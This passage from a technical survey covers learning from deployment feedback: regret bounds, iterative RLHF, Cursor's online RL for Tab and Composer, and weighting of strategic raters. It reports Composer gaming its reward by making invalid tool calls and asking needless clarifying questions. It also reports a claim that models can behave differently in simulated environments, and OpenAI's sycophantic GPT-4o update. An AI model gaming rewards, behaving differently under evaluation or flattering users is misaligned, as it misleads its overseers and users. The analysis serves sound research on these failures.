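Halving the regret takes four times as many labels. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023), who proved that any algorithm with regret of order T^(1 − β) needs at least order T^(2β) labels on some problem. No algorithm can therefore improve how the trade-off scales with T on every problem. Wu and Sun prove similar rates for a Thompson sampling method with non-linear rewards, with the regret and the number of labels averaged over a known prior.

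The other factors in the bound on labels are much less favourable. The bound is of order d⁴ · (κ + B²)²/u², where B is the maximum length of the reward weights. Even for d = 10, B = 1 and reward gaps of at most 1, a threshold of u = 0.1 gives about 37 million labels, so a learner that requested a label in every round would stay within the bound for about that many rounds. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and on the number of steps may be loose.

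The disagreement rule can select saturated comparisons, which the variance rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* avoids. If sampled reward functions estimate the gap as either 5 or 7, Wu and Sun's learner may request a label because the estimates differ by 2.

In a product, skipping a label request can also improve the responses users see. Wu and Sun count the regret of both policies in every round, whether or not the learner requests a label. But a user who won't be asked to choose needs only one response, so the developer could show just the one with the higher estimated reward.

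## Deploying each new version to users

A product that learns from its users has to release each update before it can collect their feedback on that update. Each release changes the data even if users' preferences stay the same, because people then judge the new version's responses. Feedback on earlier versions also becomes less useful.

Suppose the first version of a coding assistant often leaves out error handling, and the second version learns from users' choices to include it. Nearly every response now handles errors, so new labels mostly concern other things, such as length. The old labels are still correct, but they address a mistake that the new version rarely makes. For some training methods, old feedback is also biased and can push the model in the wrong direction.

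### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues describe an early example of repeated deployment. Their reward model was less reliable at high scores, and they suspected it had seen too few good responses. So they trained the best policy they could, let paid crowdworkers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

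The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' preferences less accurately on later data. It agreed with them on 74% of comparisons between responses from the initial model. Agreement fell to 70% when an earlier reward model had picked the best of several responses (usually 16), and to 67% for responses from the weekly RLHF models. Bai and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart.

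Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with the weekly data, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a second test with equal amounts of data and identical settings. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses, and the other from an even mixture of all three kinds of comparisons. Crowdworkers again preferred the second policy. This shows that data from better models helps, but two-thirds of the mixture was collected before the weekly cycle, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining.

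RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which leaves crowdworkers less to compare. To offset this, Bai and colleagues deployed several versions at once, taken from different weeks and points in training. Crowdworkers could then compare versions with each other, which also showed whether the newer ones were better.

Cost is the main reason for such long rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that it collects a large batch of labels between updates because updating a language model is expensive. Developers often keep old labels in the training data. Xiong and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout RLHF.

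### Rewards for accepted suggestions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, updates one of its models much more often and learns from its users. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which about 25 to 33 million requests arrive on average.

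The model has to learn when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. Jain explains the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows suggestions only above that threshold. Rewards of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion, −c for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing would set the threshold at c. The value of c reflects how much a bad suggestion disturbs the user, and at 25% one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Showing a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance loses 0.15 relative to the best choice, while withholding one with a 60% chance loses 0.35. Cursor's real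 reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere.

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and filter its output. Jain cites a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, scored each suggestion with a separate logistic regression on 11 features and skipped those that scored below 15%. Cursor chose to train Tab itself, so that the decision whether to show a suggestion could draw on everything the model represents about the code.

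Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase and the number of requests is the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. With a starting accept rate of 30%, for example, the old model would produce 30 acceptances and 70 rejections from 100 suggestions, and the new model would produce 30 acceptances and 49 rejections for the same requests. Jain doesn't give the starting rate, a margin of error or the way Cursor assigned users to the two models.

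### Why old data can mislead an update

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which needs no reward model. In a given situation, the average reward is the sum of π(a) · R(a) over all actions a, where R(a) is the expected reward of a. A small change in the model's parameters changes π(a) by π(a) · ∇log π(a), so

∇J = Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · R(a).

This is an average over actions drawn from π. The developer can estimate it by multiplying ∇log π for each suggestion that users saw by the observed reward, then averaging the results. But the estimate is correct only if the data is on-policy, meaning that those suggestions came from the policy the developer is now updating.

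Suppose the model shows either X or Y in a certain situation. Users accept X 60% of the time and Y 50% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.35 for X and 0.25 for Y. The previous version showed X 20% of the time, and the current version shows it 30%. For a parameter that sets the log-odds of X against Y, ∇log π is 0.7 for X and −0.3 for Y.

| Source of the data | Contribution of X | Contribution of Y | Average update |
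|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.0735 | −0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.0525 | +0.021 |
| Previous version | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.049 | −0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = −0.060 | −0.011 |

Training on the old data makes the better suggestion less likely, although users' preferences haven't changed. Y received more total reward only because the previous version showed it four times as often.

Subtracting the average reward from each observation, a common refinement, would correct the direction in this example but not the size. A full correction multiplies each observation by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. This requires a record of the old probabilities, and the ratios can become extreme for long responses. If each of 200 tokens is 2% more likely under the new version, the whole response gets a weight of about 52, so a few responses can dominate the update.

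Old data is less of a problem for a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed reward, a comparison from last month is as valid as one from today, whichever version generated the responses. Old comparisons don't bias the estimate, though they may involve responses that no longer matter. This is why Bai and colleagues could keep months-old comparisons in their training mixture, whereas Cursor needs a fast release cycle.

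### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a user's requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours and has five steps.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
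2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It updates all of the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for learning from real use. Developers can simulate a computer fairly accurately, but simulating the person directing the work is much harder. Frequent releases also keep the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor adds that a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently there.

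Cursor evaluated Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the starting rates or any margin of error. They also don't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points, so the results are hard to judge independently.

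Cursor gives more detail about two failures of the reward. In the first, it discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. An attempt with valid calls has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example has no effect on the update, as if its reward were 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

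Tab's reward has the same structure, but it deliberately gives zero for showing nothing. Showing nothing is the right choice when a suggestion would probably fail, whereas an invalid tool call just wastes the user's time.

In the second failure, Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring the edit rate and changed the reward to stabilise it.

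Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely in a live system but harder to sustain, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. The developer can then treat each exploit as a bug report, but only if it measures something besides the reward. Composer avoided a penalty by asking questions instead of making risky edits, so the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

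### How product feedback differs from the theory

The regret bounds assume a tidier kind of feedback than Tab or Composer receives.

| Assumption in the theory | What happens in the product | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A person compares two responses | A user reacts to one | Bounds for numerical rewards fit better than those for comparisons |
| Every round produces a label | Tab gets no label when it shows nothing | Uncertainty can stay high however many rounds pass |
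| Labels arrive before the next round | Users react up to an hour later, or never | Estimates lag behind, and the first labels may be unrepresentative |
| Labels reflect the reward that defines regret | Acceptance and surviving edits stand in for usefulness | Low regret on the signal may not mean low regret for users |
| Prompts don't depend on earlier responses | An accepted edit becomes part of the code the model sees next | Single-step bounds don't cover a whole session |

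A user who accepts or rejects a suggestion is still, in effect, comparing it with what they would have typed instead. In a Bradley–Terry model, the probability of acceptance would be σ(r(suggestion) − r(the user's own code)). The second term varies between users and between lines of code. Users might accept a closing bracket 95% of the time and a difficult function 30%, yet the function could save them far more work. Acceptance rates therefore can't rank suggestions across different situations, whereas a choice between two responses to the same prompt at least keeps the situation fixed.

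The missing labels cause the same problem as a response that the policy never produces. Suppose users would accept a kind of suggestion 40% of the time, and the model shows it with probability q. With Jain's simplified rewards, the average update to the log-odds of showing it is q(1 − q) × 0.15. This is 0.0375 at q = 50% but 0.0015 at q = 1%, about 25 times smaller. If early bad luck has made the model almost stop showing these suggestions, it will recover very slowly. An optimistic learner would keep showing them until it had good evidence that the accept rate was below 25%.

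In the linear theory, a short, fixed delay in feedback does little harm, for the same reason that infrequent refitting does little harm. A delay that depends on the outcome is more serious. Suppose 20 of 100 edits are wrong and users complain about them within an hour, while the other 80 can be confirmed as good only if they are still in the code a day later. The data from a five-hour cycle would then contain 20 failures and no successes. If the developer instead counted every edit without a complaint as a success, the data would include errors that nobody had noticed yet.

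Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect longer delays as models take on tasks that run for hours without supervision. They also expect each piece of feedback to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Learning from what users write next

Chatbots have no equivalent of pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, but users often react in their next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over one million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages repeated a request with feedback or clarification, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. A learner relying only on these two kinds of message would see about 21 requests for changes for every compliment. Satisfied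 users mostly move on or leave, and so do some users who have given up.

Jin and colleagues propose two methods, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In the first, the model rewrites its answer using the user's follow-up message, and DPO training treats the rewrite as preferred to the original. The second, which doesn't need a follow-up, summarises the user's past conversations, generates 64 responses to a new request, and scores them with a reward model that takes the summary into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the training pair.

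They trained Llama 3.1 8B and used a stronger model to compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. With the first method, Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. It reached 46.3% even when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the user's feedback, so the content of the feedback accounts for only about 6 of the 20 points gained. Quality filtering mattered more, increasing the gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points in another comparison.

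Neither RLHI method collected user feedback on the updated models. Jin and colleagues trained on fixed logs, and they replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. The users' complaints were therefore about different answers from those in the training pairs. The second method generates new responses as the policy changes, but a reward model judges them instead of users. Jin and colleagues believe that continually updating a deployed model would bring major gains, but their experiments don't test this.

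Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up without generating a rewrite. They ask how likely the model would have been to write each token of its answer if it had already seen the user's next message, o. The training signal for token y_i is

log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)].

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Given that complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. If a token's probability fell from 50% to 5%, its signal would be ln 0.1, or about −2.3. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. A conversation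 that ends after the answer gives no signal, so about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the main dataset couldn't be used.

For general training, Kleine Buening and colleagues also used logs, this time of answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They acknowledge that this biases the objective, because the logs don't include the probabilities needed to correct for the difference between models. Training on conversations selected for feedback raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on a random sample of conversations instead raised it to 50.7%, but the model's score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%.

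In a second set of experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues did keep updating the model as it interacted with users, but the users were simulated. Qwen3-4B learned to write in the style that one simulated user preferred. It beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. The same larger model played the user and judged the results, and it replied every time, which real users don't. They warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

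Cursor has since adopted a related technique. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Composer 2.5 learns from short hints that Cursor inserts at the point where the model went wrong. For instance, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. Cursor then trains the model to behave without the hint as it does with it.

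### Choosing how to release

A developer who wants to learn from deployment has to decide how often to release a new version, how many users should get it first, and what would stop or reverse the release.

Short cycles keep the data on-policy, but each one collects fewer labels and leaves less time for testing. Feedback delays also limit how short a cycle can practically be. If users typically respond after six hours, developers running a five-hour cycle must either train on feedback about an earlier version or ignore most of the feedback. Conventional releases are much less frequent. Willison notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates by spring 2025, about a year after its launch.

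The share of users who get the new version determines how quickly a test can detect a problem. Suppose 10% of interactions normally lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and the developer wants to detect a relative change of 3.13%, the size of Composer's reported improvement. An A/B test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection needs about 144,000 interactions in each group. For a product with one million interactions a day, this takes about seven hours if half the users get the new version, but two weeks if only 1% do. A small trial protects most users from a faulty version, but it can't finish within a five-hour cycle.

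Rare failures are even harder to detect. If a new version makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 interactions, a test on users needs about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of including one, and someone then has to recognise it. Targeted tests before release are a better way to find such mistakes, if the developer has thought to look for them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, and withdrew it after three days. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Decoder's *what openai wants to learn from its failed chatgpt update* reports that neither the usual evaluations nor a trial with a small number of users had revealed a problem, and that OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness. The metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests include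 the same ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, so the test provides little independent evidence.

Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive metrics. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, the company has since decided to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and has added an early testing phase.

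Rollback limits the damage only if the developer also deals with the cause. Composer would go through about 14 cycles in three days, and each later version would have built on the faulty one. Data from the withdrawn versions are off-policy for the restored model. If the reward is at fault, as with the invalid tool calls, and the developer restores old weights without changing the reward, training could produce the same behaviour again.

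Exploration in a live product also burdens users. To learn whether Tab should resume showing a suggestion it now withholds, Cursor would have to show it to people. If the suggestion's true accept rate is 10%, estimating that rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes 225 displays, about 200 of which interrupt someone with a suggestion they don't accept. Later users get most of the benefit. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that systems that learn from people have limited room to explore because they may harm users, burden them or drive them away. They recommend human oversight and offline analysis between deployments.

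How much exploration is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad response can do. An unwanted Tab suggestion is a brief distraction, and Cursor can spread a few hundred of them over many users. A bad edit from Composer can break someone's program, so it makes more sense to first try risky changes on paid testers or on a copy of the project.

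## Weighting raters who may misreport

The regret bounds in the earlier sections assume that raters answer honestly, but a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose five raters each state the probability that the first of two responses is better, and the developer averages their answers. Four raters say 40%, and the fifth believes it is 60%. If the fifth rater answers honestly, the average is 44%. By answering 100%, the fifth rater can raise it to 52%, which is closer to their own view.

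*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes giving more weight to raters who have predicted customers' preferences accurately. It was accepted for ICASSP 2025 and treats RLHF as a game between the system and its raters over T time slots.

### One time slot

A time slot might last a week and has five steps.

1. The policy from the previous slot generates a pair of responses to each of m prompts.
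2. For each pair, each of N raters reports the probability that the first response is better. A rater who believes this probability is p may report a different number, q.
3. The system takes a weighted average of the reports. In the first slot, every rater has a weight of 1.
4. The system trains a new policy on these averages by DPO and deploys it.
5. From customers' experience, the system learns which response in each pair was better. It records the outcome o as 1 if the first was better and 0 otherwise, then updates the weights.

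The system's loss on a pair is the squared error of its weighted average. Regret compares the total loss with that of the best single rater:

R(T) = Σ_t (1/m) Σ_j (average_tj − o_tj)² − min_i Σ_t (1/m) Σ_j (p_itj − o_tj)²,

where t is the slot, j the pair and i the rater. The second term uses raters' true beliefs instead of their reports, so regret also rises if the best rater misleads the system.

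### Why equal weights and the median fail

Suppose one of five raters always knows the outcome and the other four always say 50%. With equal weights, the average gives the better response a probability of 60%, for a squared error of 0.16. The best rater's error is zero, so regret is 0.16T and the average regret per slot never falls. Using the median of the five reports instead gives 50% and a regret of 0.25T.

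These are unfavourable cases. When raters make independent errors, averaging their ratings can be more accurate than relying on any one rater. But a system with fixed, equal weights can't give more weight to a rater who proves much better than the others.

Game theorists often recommend the median because it encourages honesty when people want the result to be close to their own view. Someone whose view is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. Hao and Duan instead assume that raters want weight, and this rule gives weight only to the rater whose report is the median. In equilibrium, all raters then report the same number, which could be any number from 0 to 1.

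*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) adds a third comparison, expectation–maximisation. This method infers the correct answers from the raters' reports and gives more weight to raters who agree with them. Raters can therefore increase their weight by copying the majority, even when the majority is wrong.

### Why honest reports earn the most weight

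Under Hao and Duan's mechanism, the system multiplies each rater's weight at the end of a slot by

1 − α · (the rater's mean squared error in that slot),

where α is a small step size. From the rater's point of view, the expected squared error on one pair is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report q affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p. A rater who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.21 from an honest report, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

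Other rules that reward accuracy can encourage exaggeration. With absolute error, the same rater expects an error of 0.42 from an honest report but only 0.30 from reporting 100%. In another example, from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a report within 0.2 of the outcome earns a weight of 1, one within 0.5 earns 0.5, and any other earns nothing. A rater who believes the probability is 60% can raise their expected weight from 0.3 to 0.6 by reporting 80%.

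Even with squared error, raters may gain by misreporting if their weight isn't linear in that error. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, multiplies a rater's weight by e^(−α · squared error). At α = 0.12, a rater who believes the probability is 80% maximizes their expected weight by reporting about 81%. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) recommends update rules that are linear in the loss for this reason.

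The weight in every later slot includes the factor from the current one, so a misreport lowers the rater's expected weight from then on. This argument assumes that the current slot's outcome doesn't reveal how accurate the rater will be later. If a rater expects to predict future pairs better whenever the first response wins the current slot, they can gain by reporting a slightly higher probability for that response than they believe.

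### From honest reports to √T regret

With honest raters, the regret bound follows from tracking the total weight W, which starts at N. Let L_t be the weighted average of the raters' squared errors in slot t.

1. Each slot multiplies W by 1 − αL_t, which is at most e^(−αL_t). After T slots, W is at most N · e^(−α · ΣL_t).
2. W is at least the weight of the best rater. If that rater's total error is L_best and α is at most 1/2, this weight is at least e^(−α · L_best − α²T).
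3. Combining the two bounds, taking logarithms and dividing by α gives ΣL_t − L_best ≤ (ln N)/α + αT.
4. The squared error of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squared errors, so R(T) satisfies the same bound.

Hao and Duan use a slightly looser first step, which changes the last term to 9αT/8. The sum is then smallest at α = (2/3)√(2 ln N/T), which gives

R(T) ≤ 3√(T · ln N/2).

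With five raters and 100 slots, α is about 0.12. A rater with a mean squared error of 0.05 in every slot ends with a weight of about 0.55, and one with an error of 0.30 ends with about 0.026. With one rater of the first kind and four of the second, the accurate rater's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 84%. That share passes 50% after about 46 slots, which is most of a year if each slot lasts a week.

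The guarantee is weak over 100 slots. The bound on regret is about 27, but a system that ignored its raters and always answered 50% would lose only 25. The bound on average regret falls below 0.05 per slot after about 2,900 slots, or 55 years of weekly updates. The bound is pessimistic in the example, where regret is at most about 12.

New raters may also need a long time to gain influence. According to Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a more accurate newcomer overtakes an established rater in expected weight within ln(weight ratio)/(α · accuracy gap) slots. At α = 0.12, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight needs at most 77 slots if their error is lower by 0.25, and at most about 385 if it is lower by only 0.05.

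### Raters who want a larger share

Hao and Duan assume that each rater wants to maximise their total weight over all slots. But a rater's influence on the average depends on their share of all raters' combined weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that doubling every rater's weight would leave each rater's influence unchanged. They attribute the model with unnormalised weights to *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* by Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), who had already found that honesty is easy to achieve in that model when the loss is quadratic.

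Freeman and colleagues show that the multiplication rule Hao and Duan later used no longer guarantees honesty if raters care about their share of the total weight. In their example, one rater believes 50% and all the others report 0. The others lose weight only if the outcome is 1, so the first rater's weight is a larger share of the total in that case. With five raters and α = 0.12, that rater's best report is about 52%. The distortion is small and proportional to α, so it falls like 1/√T in longer runs.

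Freeman and colleagues' algorithm, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), removes this incentive for raters who care only about the next round. It multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α · (the rater's error − the weighted average error of all raters). The weights always sum to one, so each rater's weight is also their share of the total, which depends linearly on their own error. Regret is at most 2√(T · ln N), slightly below Hao and Duan's bound.

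Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts of 267 American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. Its regret was almost the same as that of the ordinary multiplication rule, so the stronger incentive for honesty reduced accuracy only slightly. But both algorithms used the same existing forecasts, so the test doesn't show whether people would forecast more honestly under WSU. Hedge did better than both. With squared error and honest reports, its regret can be of order ln N, which doesn't grow with T. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a rule that ensures honesty can do as well.

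Raters who plan several rounds ahead can still gain a negligible amount by misreporting under WSU. A third algorithm, ELF-X, prevents this. It holds a lottery after each outcome, gives accurate raters better odds, and follows the rater with the most wins. Freeman and colleagues couldn't prove that its regret is sublinear. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) also addresses the problem of combining sublinear regret with truthful reporting by raters who plan ahead, and its proof assumes that beliefs are independent across rounds.

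Honesty is harder to guarantee when the system hears from only one rater per round. Freeman and colleagues' version of WSU for this case has regret of order T^(2/3), and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* reports that no choice of the algorithm's parameters improves this worst-case rate. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper claims √T regret with one rater per round, but it again assumes that raters care about total weight.

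### Raters who want a different policy

A rater may care more about what the model will do than about their weight. Suppose a rater wants the model to recommend a certain product, which appears in one of the 50 pairs in each slot. The rater believes there is a 10% chance that customers will prefer the response recommending it, but reports 100%. At α = 0.12, this lowers their weight by about 0.2% per slot. With a fifth of the total weight, the rater raises the average for that pair by 18 percentage points. Because the mechanism spreads the penalty over all 50 pairs, a rater who lies about only one loses little weight.

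In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who want to influence the final policy. Their setting is offline, and the aim is to maximise raters' average utility. They prove that a single strategic rater can make an existing method's output almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

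Complete protection against misreporting can also reduce average utility. If honesty is always the best strategy for each of k raters, the policy may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that any method with this property must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept that raters will have a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates a separate reward for each rater, takes the median of each reward weight across raters, and chooses a policy cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. With n labels per rater, the possible gain from lying shrinks like 1/√n. This bound requires that each rater's data cover the possible policies well and that the developer can vary the average of each feature independently.

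### What the mechanism learns from customers

Hao and Duan's mechanism needs a true outcome for every pair. In their 2024 paper, the task is to summarise Reddit posts, and customers' experience of the new policy is supposed to reveal which of two earlier summaries was better. In practice, the system would probably have to show customers both summaries. It could then train directly on the customers' choices, and the raters' main advantage would be answering one slot earlier.

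The 2026 paper avoids much of this difficulty by using factual questions, such as whether a road is congested. Drivers can report what they see, and their reports can later be checked against official data from nearly 40,000 road sensors in California. This makes the outcomes more credible but leaves out most of the subjective judgements that developers use RLHF for.

For subjective questions, the model also uses one number for both a rater's own preference and their prediction of customers' preferences. If 70% of customers prefer the first response, a rater who dislikes it can keep the most weight by reporting 70%. The system then learns what raters expect customers to choose, which may be useful but isn't the raters' own view. Customers' choices may also depend on earlier versions of the language model.

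Errors in the outcomes change the best report too. Hao and Duan say their mechanism is robust to limited noise. But if raters know that 10% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, a rater who thinks an outcome is 90% likely should report 82%.

Using the best single rater as the benchmark can set too low a standard. Suppose half the prompts concern coding and half medicine. One rater has an error of 0.05 on coding and 0.25 on medicine, and another has the reverse. Each averages 0.15, while a system that used the better rater for each subject would average 0.05. Hao and Duan's guarantee only ensures that the system's error approaches 0.15.

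Low regret here also doesn't imply a good policy. R(T) measures how well the weighted average predicts outcomes for the pairs that the system collects. If both responses to a medical question are dangerous, a perfect prediction identifies only the less dangerous one. Hao and Duan don't prove any bound on the quality of the policies trained by DPO.

Hao and Duan's 2024 simulation doesn't fill this gap. It uses real Reddit posts, but they generated both the raters' preferences and the true outcomes at random. In a run with five raters, 100 slots and 50 pairs per slot, more accurate raters received higher weights. With 100 raters, average regret fell towards zero under the mechanism but stayed positive under equal weights and the median.

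Hao and Duan don't explain how they made some raters more accurate than others. If all preferences had been independent and uniform between 0 and 1, every rater would have had an expected squared error of 1/3. The average of 100 raters would have been close to 50%, with a squared error of about 0.25, so equal weights would have beaten the best rater and had negative regret. The simulation must therefore have linked preferences to outcomes in some way.

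### Paying for honest feedback

Payments can reward accuracy without making one rater's reward depend on another's weight. A developer could pay $1 minus the squared error for each report. By the calculation above, a rater would then maximise expected pay by reporting honestly. A rater who wants to promote a product, as in the earlier example, would lose an expected $0.81 by reporting 100% instead of 10%, but might accept that loss.

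*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues (2024) that applies Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments to fine-tuning. In such schemes, participants pay for the effect of their reports on everyone else, which removes the gain from exaggeration. Hao and Duan object that payments complicate billing and that most existing schemes cover only a single round. Kleine Buening and colleagues also think payments are often impractical. This objection is weaker for annotators whom the developer already pays.

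When there is no outcome to check, peer prediction can base payments on how raters' answers relate to one another. Bayesian truth serum, for example, asks raters for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so raters can earn the reward without sharing the majority's opinion.

### Limiting the damage from false labels

Another approach makes no assumption about what raters want and limits the effect of false labels on the learner. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees both responses and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. The adversary can flip at most C labels in total. For linear rewards with d features, their algorithm has regret of order

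d · (√T + C) / s,

ignoring logarithms. Here s is the smallest slope σ′ over the reward gaps that can occur, so dividing by s is the same as multiplying by κ as defined earlier. The algorithm gives less weight to labels on pairs that earlier comparisons say little about, because a false label there could change the estimate most.

With d = 10 and T = 10,000, the first term is 1,000, leaving out s and constants. Flipping 1% of the labels makes the second term 1,000 as well. If one of five raters supplies a fifth of the labels and flips all of them, the second term is 20,000, and the bound no longer guarantees learning. Unlike Hao and Duan's mechanism, the algorithm doesn't track which rater gave each label, so it can't learn to ignore that rater.

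The learner must also choose how many false labels to tolerate. If it tolerates √T, the regret bound keeps the same order in d and T as with honest labels. If the true number is higher, Di and colleagues offer no useful guarantee. For a fixed list of responses, Saha and Gaillard prove that regret remains sublinear as long as total corruption grows more slowly than T.

Raters can also be wrong without intending to mislead. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models raters who misjudge the reward gap between two options but improve with experience. Their misjudgement in the t-th comparison is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. The paper proves that in the worst case any learner has regret of at least order d · max(√T, T^ρ), even if it knows ρ, and gives an algorithm whose regret matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

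With ρ = 3/4, the largest possible misjudgement falls by 90% over 10,000 comparisons. T^ρ is then 1,000, while √T is 100. The √T rate stays unchanged only if the misjudgements shrink at least as fast as 1/√t.

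## Detecting when deployment changes the feedback

Honest feedback can still mislead a developer if the deployed model changes what users want or which users remain. Suppose a product can answer in style A, which explains its reasoning, or style B, which gives only the answer. Of 100 users, 60 favour A and 40 favour B. The developer deploys A. No user's preference changes, but 20% of B's remaining supporters leave in each time slot. After three slots, about 20 of them are left, and A's share of the remaining users has risen from 60% to about 75%.

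In a reward model fitted to these users' choices, the departures would count as evidence of quality and raise the estimated reward gap from 0.41 to 1.07. With a uniform reference policy and η = 1, the optimal policy would then produce A 75% of the time instead of 60%, giving B's supporters more reason to leave. The satisfaction rate also rises from 60% to 75%, although the number of satisfied users stays at 60.

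### Three causes of the same shift

Two other causes could produce the same rise. Preferences may drift for reasons unrelated to the product, such as students wanting explanations as exams approach. The product may also influence its users, so people who read explanations every day come to expect them.

Suppose a second group of 100 similar users keeps an old version that uses both styles equally often. The table shows both groups after three slots.

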